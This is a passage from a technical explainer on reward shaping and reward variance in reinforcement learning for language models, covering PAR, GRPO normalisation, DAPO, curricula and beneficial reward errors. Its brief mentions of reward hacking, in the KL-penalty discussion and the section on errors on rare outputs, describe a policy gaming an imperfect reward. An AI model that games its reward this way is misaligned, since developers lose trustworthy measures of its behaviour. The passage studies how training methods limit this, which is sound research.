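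Rescaling rewards linearly between their minimum and maximum did nearly as well as PAR, so the shape of the sigmoid seems to matter little. A stronger effective KL penalty may explain much of the benefit of both methods. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005, a tenth of the value that Razin and colleagues used. The slope of the sigmoid is never above 0.25, so PAR is equivalent to at least quadrupling this coefficient. If the rewards span a range of 10, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 is equivalent to multiplying it by 10. In a separate test with raw rewards, Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking. Wang and colleagues controlled for differences in the effective penalty by comparing policies at equal KL divergence.

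The second epoch gives better evidence for the shape of the curve. The win rate fell for the policy trained with minimum-maximum rescaling but stayed high for the PAR policy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR improves the best checkpoint of a run only slightly. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, which makes it easier to decide when to stop training.

PAR made less difference under GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 68% to 52% under the raw reward and ended at about 62% under PAR. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better, at 84% compared with 81%. Fu and colleagues suspect that PAR mainly helps by keeping PPO's value function stable, and GRPO doesn't have one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also undoes much of the flattening. For example, if three outputs have centred rewards of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2, GRPO turns the raw rewards into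 advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sigmoid shrinks the gaps more than fifty-fold, but after GRPO's division the advantages are still −1.26, 0.08 and 1.18.

### Slow on purpose

Once a policy's outputs score well above the reference, both curves make their transformed rewards almost equal, so the gradient is small. This is the problem that Razin and colleagues' theorems describe, but it is useful if high scores are unreliable. In the PPO experiments, PAR's preference score tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8 (a centred reward of 1.4) and was a poorer guide beyond that, so slower training there gives up little real improvement.

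How much PAR reduces the reward for further improvement depends on the reference. If the initial policy is bad at a task and its outputs serve as the reference, a merely decent output may score 4 points above them, and PAR then adds little reward for doing better. Under the log-sigmoid, setting the reference too high puts nearly all outputs on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation has no effect. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good but achievable for the policy. PAR also produces most of its reward variance at the start of training, when the policy has the most to learn and high scores are still rare.

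Flattening is also useful when developers add a learned reward to rewards from automatic checks. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, used GRPO to train a small model to draw floor plans. The automatic checks, such as one for overlapping rooms, gave bounded rewards, but the reward model's score $R$ was unbounded and dominated the sum. GRPO doesn't correct this, because it cancels the scale of the total reward but not the relative scale of its parts. The team replaced $R$ with $\tanh(R/\alpha)$, a curve shaped like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. Values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 4 worked well, while 10 made the policy do worse on the automatic checks.

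### Stretching the rewards within a group

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, set out to raise reward variance directly. Their method, GRPOVI, samples a group of $n$ outputs and sorts them so that $r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots\ge r_n$. It then replaces these rewards with the values $z_1,\dots,z_n$ that solve

$$\max_z \sum_{i=1}^n p_i z_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i z_i=\sum_i p_i r_i,\quad z_1\ge z_2\ge\dots\ge z_n,\quad m\le z_i\le M.$$

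The weights $p_i$ are the initial policy's probabilities for the outputs, rescaled to sum to one within the group. The weighted mean stays fixed, so maximising the sum of squares maximises the variance. Pushing a higher reward up and a lower one down always increases the sum, so rewards in the solution sit at the bounds wherever possible. Yang and colleagues prove that the solution has at most three distinct values, which are the upper bound $M$, the lower bound $m$ and a single value in between. They also give an algorithm that finds the solution almost instantly.

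With equal weights and bounds of 0 and 1, rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The mean stays at 0.55, while the variance rises almost 17-fold, from 0.0125 to 0.2075.

Yang and colleagues tested GRPOVI on a Pythia policy with two public reward models, using ArmoRM as the ground truth. They sampled eight outputs per prompt and ran each configuration four times. With each reward model, GRPOVI reached a clearly higher ground truth reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, on both training and test prompts.

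The higher variance can't be the direct cause, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation afterwards. In the example, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 under ordinary GRPO, and 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21 under GRPOVI. The average squared advantage is 1 in both cases, but GRPOVI divides the credit differently, giving more to the second-best output and less to the best.

It also discards part of the ranking. The two best outputs in the example are now tied, although one had scored higher. In a group of eight with equal weights, four outputs might get 1, one an intermediate value and three 0, which leaves 9 of the 28 pairs tied. These ties could help if small differences between good outputs are mostly noise, but they make the reward model less accurate by the usual definition.

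An output's new reward also depends on the rest of the group. The output that scored 0.5 gets 0.2 in the example, but it would get 1 in a group with rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the result. If all four original rewards were 0.25 higher, the new rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, and the third output's advantage would change from negative to positive. The constant is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect which outputs training favours.

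One output will often carry nearly all the weight in its group. For example, if two 100-token outputs have average token probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55 (geometric means), the first is about 6,000 times more probable as a whole. The dominant output's reward must stay almost the same to preserve the weighted mean, while every output that scored higher goes to $M$ and every output that scored lower goes to $m$. In such groups GRPOVI mostly rewards outputs for scoring higher than the one most likely under the initial policy, which makes it closer to PAR than it appears in the example with equal weights.

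Yang and colleagues prove that their adjustment raises the reward variance over all possible outputs, but the increase can be tiny because only the sampled outputs get new rewards. If a group contains eight different outputs, each with a probability of 1 in 38,000, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance can rise by at most about 0.00005. Razin and colleagues' theorem on training time also assumes a fixed reward function, whereas GRPOVI changes the rewards with every group. The faster training therefore needs another explanation. Repeating the comparison with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would help show whether the extra variance contributes to it.

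## When every sampled answer scores alike

A learned reward model rarely gives two different outputs exactly the same score, but an automatic check often does, because it scores every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. Many developers now train reasoning models on such rewards, so low reward variance has become routine. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a hard problem and all eight are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. The same happens when all eight are right. Stretching the rewards within a group, as GRPOVI does, can't help in either case because the rewards are identical.

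### How common zero-variance groups are

If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ answers has zero variance with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

The table gives this probability for four values of $p$. The last row gives the average probability over Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated this average in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each problem.

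| Chance of a right answer | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Big-Math average | 59% | 44% | 32% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded answers gave 43%, so the formula works well. Larger groups could still help with some of the 11.2% of problems that Llama solved in none or all of its 64 attempts, although Bay and Yearick treat these problems as ones that no group size can help with. If Llama's success rate on a problem is 1%, it will still fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

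Other problem collections show a similar pattern. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B, before any training, failed all eight attempts on 34% of 37,970 competition-style problems and succeeded in all eight on 17%. On a set of programming problems, these two shares totaled 68%. The waste continues during training, because problems that the policy has mastered produce groups of all-correct answers. With eight answers per prompt, about 48% of groups still had zero variance over 1,000 steps.

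### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. To see the effect on a mixed group, suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are right and each right answer scores $g$ more than each wrong one. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the right answers and $\bar s_-$ for the average over the wrong ones. Subtracting the group's mean reward, without any division, gives the update

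$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) = g\,\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

The standard deviation of the rewards is $g\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Dividing by it leaves

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),$$

which Bay and Yearick derive for rewards of 0 and 1. The gap $g$ has cancelled, but the mix of right and wrong answers still matters. An even split gives the longest update, and a group with one right answer in eight gives about two thirds of that.

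In a very large group, $k/G$ approaches $p$ and the average update becomes $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is the gradient of a different objective, because

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The division changes what the policy maximises from its average success rate to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The two objectives can rank improvements differently. Raising one prompt's success rate from 50% to 58% adds more to the average success rate than raising another's from 5% to 10%, but it adds less to the arcsine objective (0.16 compared with 0.19).

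For a policy that controls each prompt's success rate $p$ through a single logit, the size of a prompt's update changes from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Prompts with success rates near one half still get the largest updates, but the updates for very easy and very hard prompts are now larger relative to them. The next table shows a prompt's average update as a percentage of the update for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. The last column applies the formula for mixed groups to groups of eight.

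| Chance of a right answer | No division | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 44% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 20% | 6% |

In groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation changes the balance between prompts far less than the arcsine formula implies. The standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division multiplies the update by a number between 2 and 3. A prompt that the policy almost never solves gets an update only from the few groups that contain a right answer, and those updates are multiplied by at most 3. On Big-Math, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would get 24.7% of the total gradient in very large groups, compared with 13.9% without the division. When Bay and Yearick simulated groups of eight, with a separate one-parameter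 policy for each of 6,000 prompts, the division raised that share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

### The case against the division and the case for it

Liu and colleagues objected in 2025 that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards overweights very easy and very hard questions, an effect they called difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes this division and a normalisation for answer length. Its advantage equals the RLOO advantage times a constant, so a developer who cares about the share of problems solved can train on exactly that.

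Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies the checker's mistakes more in lopsided groups than in evenly split ones. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly eight times and the checker wrongly rejects one of the answers, perhaps because of its format. Without the division, the rejected answer has an advantage of −0.875. With it, the advantage is −2.65, about three times as large. In an evenly split group, the division only doubles the advantages.

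The main argument for dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, concerns how large a step is safe. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) study the curvature of each prompt's success rate, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. Where curvature is low, an algorithm can take a longer step without overshooting. They prove that a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times its reward variance. That bound alone would suggest dividing by the variance, but curvature can rise during a step, and their bound over all the parameters a step can reach is proportional to the standard deviation.

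The proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, that the logits are linear in the parameters, and that the algorithm uses exact gradients and variances. The comparison with plain policy gradient also assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect any other. Under these assumptions, GRPO has the smaller upper bound on the remaining gradient if 2.5 times the average standard deviation is below 1. This condition held in the training runs the team measured. But a smaller upper bound doesn't prove faster training, and the condition already held during the first 100 iterations, when the methods performed alike.

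The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models and groups of eight sampled answers. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, which the researchers split by difficulty, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model and problems | Division by each prompt's standard deviation | Division by the batch's standard deviation | No division |
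|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, easier GSM8K | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 1.5B, harder GSM8K | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| 7B, MATH levels 1–5 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

The per-prompt division improved the smaller model's results by 2.1, 2.9 and 4.2 points over no division. Different weights for different prompts can't account for all of this, because dividing by the batch's standard deviation produced 38% to 48% of the gain without changing the prompts' relative weights within a batch. That part must come from the overall size of the steps, which changes over training in a way that the optimizer does not fully cancel. All the methods used the learning rate that suited training without the division, but the team found similar results when it tuned each method separately.

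The division made no clear difference for the 7B model. The model had already solved 68% of the training problems before reinforcement learning began, so few prompts still gave a gradient, and those had similar success rates. In a single run on harder problems, training with the division ended about six points higher on a separate competition test than training without it. Ge and colleagues conclude that the division helps when the prompts still being learned differ in difficulty.

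The dispute matters less if the policy can eventually solve every prompt, because both objectives have the same optimum and the division only changes the order and speed of learning. If improving on some prompts makes the policy worse on others, the choice of objective affects the final policy. Ge and colleagues also propose a compromise, IS-GRPO, which keeps the division but samples each prompt in proportion to its estimated standard deviation. A prompt with half the standard deviation is sampled half as often, but the division doubles its update, so on average the update follows the gradient of the plain success rate. In the 7B experiment, IS-GRPO scored 87.1, one point higher than training without the division.

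### Reward variance after normalisation

GRPO puts every mixed group on the same scale, which makes reward variance irrelevant in some cases but not others. Two earlier cases with equal reward variance show the difference: close rewards (0.52 and 0.50, equally likely) and a rare good output (a reward of 1 with probability 0.0001, and 0 otherwise). The table gives the time until the better output has a probability of 0.9 in the tabular model, using the average update and the same learning rate throughout.

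| Update | Close rewards | Rare good output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 332 | 5,015 |
| Divided by the standard deviation, very large groups | 2.7 | 103 |
| Divided by the standard deviation, groups of 8 | 3.2 | about 1,900 |
| Natural policy gradient | 110 | 11 |

Normalisation almost entirely removes the slowdown caused by close rewards. When the good output is rare, groups of eight speed up training less than threefold, and only about one group in 1,250 contains that output. The natural gradient is more effective against rarity than against close rewards.

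With a learned reward model, the division also amplifies small scoring errors as much as small real differences. It therefore suits a reward model whose small score gaps are trustworthy, such as Narrow from the sky example, and harms training when those gaps are mostly noise. If all the rewards are equal, there are no differences to amplify.

### Discarding groups after sampling

The most direct remedy is to keep sampling. DAPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates answers for extra prompts, discards any group whose answers all score the same, and continues until the batch is full.

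Discarding a group with no reward gradient doesn't change the sum of the gradients. DAPO in effect uses a larger batch, whose size adjusts to the number of discarded groups, and this requires generating more text. Koyluoglu measured how much more with Qwen3-1.7B, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and running each method twice. Every step used eight prompts with eight answers each. The accuracies are for 500 held-out problems, of which the model got 37.5% right before this training.

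| How the method chooses prompts | Accuracy (%) | Zero-variance groups in training | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.2 | 46% | 64 |
| At random, after removing prompts solved 0 or 8 times out of 8 | 41.2 | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed weights that favour harder but solvable prompts | 41.6 | 19% | 64 |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 42.3 | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5 | 0% (discards 50%) | 137 |

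DAPO reached the highest accuracy but generated more than twice as many answers. Random selection with 16 prompts per step is a fairer baseline for it, and that generated 128 answers and scored 41.4%. DAPO's lead over this baseline is 1.1 points, which is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.8 points for single runs.

### Predicting which prompts will produce a mixture

The Thompson-sampled curriculum is designed to avoid generating the wasted groups. Before training, it sorts the prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. It then keeps an estimate of each bin's current reward standard deviation and of how uncertain that estimate is. To pick a prompt, the algorithm draws a random value for every bin from its range of plausible estimates and chooses the bin with the highest value. It therefore chooses high-variance bins often, and occasionally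 returns to bins it hasn't used for a while.

The curriculum matched DAPO with fewer than half as many generated answers per training run. But the sorting requires 303,760 answers before training starts, while a 250-step run generates only 16,000. At these sizes, a developer would have to use the same bins for about 17 runs before the curriculum required fewer total answers than DAPO. The two simpler methods in the table, which also scored higher than random selection, depend on the same preliminary measurements.

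Random selection also does better, reaching 41.6%, when the 64 answers per step are split into four prompts with 16 answers each. That matches the fixed weights and is only 0.6 points behind the curriculum. Across ten batch shapes, the curriculum's average lead was also 0.6 points, and it lost in three of the four configurations with four prompts per step.

The curriculum removed between 55% and 96% of zero-variance groups, depending on the batch shape, but the share removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. With only ten batch shapes, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. The gain did correlate strongly (0.88) with how much the prompts within a step varied in difficulty. However, when Koyluoglu increased this variety directly, accuracy improved much less than the correlation suggested, so the cause of the gain is still unclear.

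The curriculum mainly made the policy more reliable on problems that it could already solve sometimes. Averaged over the batch shapes, the policy solved 15.1% of test problems in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2% under random selection. It solved slightly fewer problems at least once, 75.0% compared with 75.5%, as one would expect when the method almost never trains on the third of the prompts that the untrained model always failed. Exact ties are rare when answers can earn partial credit. On a research task where a judge gave points for each item on a checklist, only 1.1% of groups had zero variance.

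### Giving more answers to the prompts that need them

An algorithm can also decide how many answers to generate for each prompt as it goes. VIGOR, the method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026), starts with two answers for every prompt in the batch. It keeps the half of the prompts with the highest reward variance and generates four more answers for each. It then halves the set again and generates eight more for each remaining prompt. After a final halving, it generates 16 more for each prompt in the remaining eighth of the batch. The average is eight answers per prompt, as in ordinary GRPO, but a single prompt can get anywhere from 2 to 30.

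Two answers are little evidence for dropping a prompt. A prompt with a success rate of 50% gives two answers with the same score half the time, and one with a success rate of 10% does so 82% of the time. VIGOR therefore drops many useful prompts early, though they may come up again in a later epoch. About 20% of the answers used for training still came from groups without any signal.

Jiang and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and VIGOR raised their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.3 points over GRPO with the same number of answers. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on these benchmarks, which inflates all the scores somewhat. On programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved rose from 44.0% to 45.7% over three runs. Choosing prompts by variance also worked better than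 choosing them by difficulty or at random.

The paper's formula for how much faster VIGOR should train is less convincing than these results. It assumes that reward variance across prompts has a Pareto distribution, which allows arbitrarily large values, but the variance cannot exceed 1 when the rewards are 1 and −1.

The same experiments included GRESO, which skips a prompt more and more often if its recent groups had zero variance. With the same number of generated answers as GRPO, it scored lower for three of the four models and 0.1 points higher for the other. With about twice as many answers, it beat GRPO for all four models. Another method, PODS, generates a large pool of answers to each prompt and trains on a subset whose rewards differ widely. It needed 5.3 times as many generated answers as VIGOR to reach the same score, because most of the pool went unused.

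### Non-zero advantages for uniform groups

RL-ZVP, from a 2026 paper by Le and colleagues, keeps the zero-variance groups and gives their answers nonzero advantages. It bases these on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about each token.

Prompts that the policy never solves need a signal from outside the reward. Giving every answer to such a prompt the same negative advantage would achieve nothing on average, because the updates against the different wrong answers cancel, just as a baseline's effect does. RL-ZVP avoids this by treating tokens differently. Whether its update goes in the right direction then depends on how well uncertainty indicates which tokens deserve credit or blame, and this can't be determined by checking the final answer.

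In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, RL-ZVP scored 0.3 and 0.7 points above GRPO for the two smallest models and 0.8 and 0.5 points below it for the other two. It scored below VIGOR for all four. The differences from GRPO are too small and inconsistent to show a benefit, although Jiang and colleagues developed a competing method.

### Testing the Variance-Progress Theorem

The methods that favour high-variance prompts assume that such prompts produce faster learning. *MMR1* offers a proof, the "Variance-Progress Theorem", whose lower bound on the gain from one step is proportional to $c_{\min}$ times the reward variance. The theorem requires a limit on the curvature of the expected reward, a sufficiently small step and a constant $c_{\min}>0$, the same for every prompt, such that

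$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|^2\ge c_{\min}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)].$$

The requirement on $c_{\min}$ fails even for a tabular policy with one right and one wrong answer. The squared gradient norm is $2p^2(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so their ratio is $2p(1-p)$. This ratio is 0.5 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.02 at a success rate of 1%. It approaches zero as prompts get harder, so no positive constant works for all of them. If each prompt has its own constant, $c_{\min}$ times the variance is just the squared gradient norm, and the bound only restates the familiar fact that a small step along the gradient increases a smooth function in proportion to the squared gradient norm.

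*MMR1* argues that the assumption holds, under mild conditions, if the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, meaning that every change in the parameters changes the policy's probabilities. A small example shows that this is not enough. A policy with a single parameter $\theta$ gives three answers the logits $-\theta$, 0 and $\theta$, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 1. At $\theta=0$ the answers are equally likely, the Fisher information is 2/3, and the reward variance is 2/9. Yet the gradient of the expected reward is zero, because raising $\theta$ makes one good answer more likely and the other less likely by the same amount.

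The theorem is most believable for prompts with moderate success rates and a policy flexible enough to tell their answers apart. The paper's sampling method partly relies on such prompts. It fills half of each batch at random and half by a score that combines $p(1-p)$ with the diversity of the reasoning in the answers. For a 3-billion-parameter model that reasons about images, this raised the average over five benchmarks from 51.8 under ordinary GRPO to 52.9. Gradients were larger than with random sampling, as the theory predicts. But in follow-up tests, which used a configuration that needed less compute, only four of the 15 settings scored above 51.8. Scoring prompts by $p(1-p)$ alone gave 51.2.

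### Starting from zero reward

Methods for choosing prompts cannot help if the policy fails every prompt it has. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) study this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of connections describing a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. The model never found a correct path. Supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning had ended similar stalls in other experiments, but the researchers left it out so that they could compare reinforcement learning methods on their own.

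Dr. GRPO failed, as expected, and so did three methods that should provide a richer signal. VinePPO rewards each reasoning step according to how much it raises the chance of success, which it estimates by completing the answer several times from before and after the step. All the completions failed, so every step got an advantage of zero. Rewarding Progress uses a different model to complete the answers. With models that solved about 65% and 85% of these graphs, half or more of the steps received non-zero advantages. The policy still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters or words, perhaps because steps that help a capable model are of little use to a weak one. The third method, which trains the policy to get at least one of several attempts right, either became unstable or made no progress.

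When half of the training graphs were easier ones, with only five branches of five nodes, the policy trained with Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large graphs too, with no change to the algorithm. The policy got some answers right and some wrong on the easier graphs, and what it learned from them carried over to the large ones. One of the helpers had trained only on graphs of this easier size and still solved about 65% of the large ones. This fits the exception in *KARL*, where training on some prompts enabled a policy to solve others that had supplied no gradient.

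Easier problems helped only when the method the policy learned from them also worked on the hard ones. With graphs of two branches, the policy learned to check two branches and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. With branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training set but still failed the hard half. Training on an equal mix of all four kinds of graph succeeded, so a developer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty in advance.

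The study covers one artificial task and one small model, so it doesn't show how well this recipe works for mathematics or programming. It does show a limit of choosing prompts by reward variance. Rewards varied enough on both the two-branch and five-branch graphs for the policy to learn, but it learned a method that worked on the hard problems only when trained on the five-branch graphs.

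## Reward errors that slow training and reward errors that speed it up

Reward variance limits how fast a policy can change, but doesn't determine which outputs gain probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues study the latter in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They prove that some errors in a reward function don't affect training, and that training with others raises the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth reward itself.

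### Which outputs gain probability

Their setting is a single prompt, a finite list of outputs and a linear softmax policy. Each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle$. Outputs with similar features therefore share parameters. The gradient of the expected reward is $\sum_z \pi_\theta(z)A(z)\phi(z)$, so under gradient flow an output's logit changes at the rate

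$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle = \pi_\theta(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi_\theta(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

The first term is the output's effect on its own logit, and the sum is the effect of all other outputs on that logit. If the feature vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the sum is zero and the policy behaves like a tabular one, with each logit changing at a rate equal to its output's probability times its advantage.

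Shang and colleagues illustrate their results with rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a middling one and −1 for the rest. The table applies these rewards to the blue-sky prompt, with invented probabilities that make the expected reward 0.

| Output | Initial probability | Ground truth reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and simple | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
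| B, correct but full of jargon | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C, wrong | 0.45 | −1 | −1 | −0.45 |

A has the largest advantage, but B's logit rises eight times as fast because the policy writes B ten times as often.

### Errors that make little difference

An output whose reward is below the initial expected reward usually loses probability. The expected reward never falls under gradient flow, so the output's advantage stays negative throughout training, and its exact reward matters little. If a reward model gave C −0.5 instead of −1, the expected reward would start at 0.225 and C would still lose probability. Crude, the fast but inaccurate reward model, ranked three outputs in reverse order, but this did almost no harm because all three scored below the initial expected reward. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign. But an error does matter if it gives the best output a low reward,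 and an output with a low reward can still gain probability if its features closely resemble those of high-reward outputs.

Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces are also benign. This is obvious when an algorithm works from samples, since it will rarely see those outputs. It also holds for exact gradients, because the softmax gradient multiplies each output's advantage by its probability. Suppose two reward functions differ by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of outputs with initial probability $\pi_0$. The policies trained on them stay within total variation distance $\epsilon$ up to time $T$ if

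$$\pi_0 \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector.

The exponential makes this guarantee short-lived. For a tabular policy, a reward error of 2 and a tolerance of 0.01, the outputs must have a combined probability below about 1 in 2 million for the guarantee to last one unit of time. For five units, the limit is about $2\times10^{-24}$. An error on a rare output can be harmless early in training but lead to reward hacking later if the policy starts producing that output.

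### When the correct reward trains slowly

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives B, the jargon-filled answer, −1 instead of 0.8. The next table compares training on this reward with training on the ground truth, using gradient flow on the tabular policy. Each variance is calculated from the reward used for training.

| Time | Correct reward: probability of A | Correct reward: expected ground truth reward | Correct reward: variance | Low reward for B: probability of A | Low reward for B: expected ground truth reward | Low reward for B: variance |
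|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 140 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.01 |

With the error, A reaches a probability of 0.9 after about 13 units of time. With the correct reward, the policy first moves almost entirely to B, and A takes roughly 560 units to reach 0.9. An error like this helps when the middling output scores above the initial average and the policy produces it more often than the best output.

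The error helps only after about time 10. Before then, the policy trained on the correct reward has the higher ground truth reward, because moving from wrong answers to jargon is a real improvement. A developer who plans a very short run, or who would be satisfied with B, has no reason to want the error.

Mei and colleagues observed this attraction to middling outputs experimentally in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020). They proved that a policy already concentrated on a suboptimal output takes a long time to leave it, but when and how strongly a policy becomes concentrated remained open.

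### Why the policy gets stuck

The main theorem addresses this question for orthogonal feature vectors of length 1. It assumes one best output $y^*$, one middling output $y_{\mathrm{med}}$, and any number of bad outputs that share the lowest reward. Let $t_*$ be the time until the expected ground truth reward is within a chosen distance of the best possible, where that distance is smaller than the gap between the best and middling rewards. Let $t_*^{\text{no-med}}$ be the same time when the proxy gives $y_{\mathrm{med}}$ the lowest reward and is otherwise correct. If $y^*$ starts out rare enough, then

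$$t_* \ge c_1\,\pi_0(y^*)^{-14/13}, \qquad t_*^{\text{no-med}} \le c_2\,\pi_0(y^*)^{-1},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $c_1$ and $c_2$ don't depend on how small $\pi_0(y^*)$ is. The difference between the two times therefore grows without limit as $y^*$ becomes rarer.

The proof for the slow case first shows that $y^*$ loses probability. For a tabular policy,

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\Big(\pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2A(z)\Big).$$

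An output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the policy's average logit. At first the logit of $y_{\mathrm{med}}$ rises much faster than that of $y^*$, so $y^*$ becomes less likely even though its advantage is positive.

Next, Shang and colleagues bound how much $y^*$ loses. Write $p$ for its probability and $m$ for that of $y_{\mathrm{med}}$. They show that during the early part of training

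$$\frac{dp}{dt} \le -0.3\,p\,m^2A(y_{\mathrm{med}}), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} \le 2.1\,m^2(1-m)\,A(y_{\mathrm{med}}).$$

Dividing the first inequality by the second removes time and the advantage. Integrating the result shows that $p$ shrinks at least as fast as $(1-m)^{1/7}$.

The unusual exponent comes from this seventh root. Here $\gamma$ is defined so that $p$ starts at a constant times $\gamma^{13/14}$. By the time the expected reward is within $\sqrt\gamma$ of the middling reward, $1-m$ is at most of order $\sqrt\gamma$, so $p$ has been multiplied by a factor of at most order $\gamma^{1/14}$ and is now at most of order $\gamma$. The proof then shows that $p$ keeps falling until the expected reward is within $\gamma$ of the middling reward. At that point $1-m$ is also at most of order $\gamma$, or equivalently $\pi_0(y^*)^{14/13}$.

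The policy is now nearly deterministic, so its gradient almost vanishes, with a norm of at most a constant times $1-m$. The outputs that must gain probability are also rare, so $1-m$ can grow at a rate of at most a constant times $(1-m)^2$. Therefore $1/(1-m)$, which starts at order $1/\gamma$ or more, can fall no faster than a constant rate, and the policy takes time of order $1/\gamma$ to leave the middling output.

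In the fast case, every output except $y^*$ has the lowest reward, so the argument Razin and colleagues used for their fast but inaccurate reward model applies. It gives a time of order $1/\pi_0(y^*)$.

The bounds are very loose. If $y^*$ becomes a thousand times rarer, the lower bound for the slow case rises about 1,700-fold and the upper bound for the fast case rises 1,000-fold. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target reward of 0.9, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound only when $\pi_0(y^*)$ is below about $10^{-78}$. The assumptions are also narrow. For these rewards, the bad outputs must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and $y^*$ must start below about one in a million, so the policy already writes the middling output at least 92% of the time. The theorem shows that such a policy becomes far more concentrated, but it doesn't cover the less concentrated policy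 in the table above. Simulations by Shang and colleagues help to fill this gap. With exact gradients and the same three reward levels, the delay grew as $y^*$ became rarer relative to $y_{\mathrm{med}}$, and the trends were similar with gradients estimated from samples.

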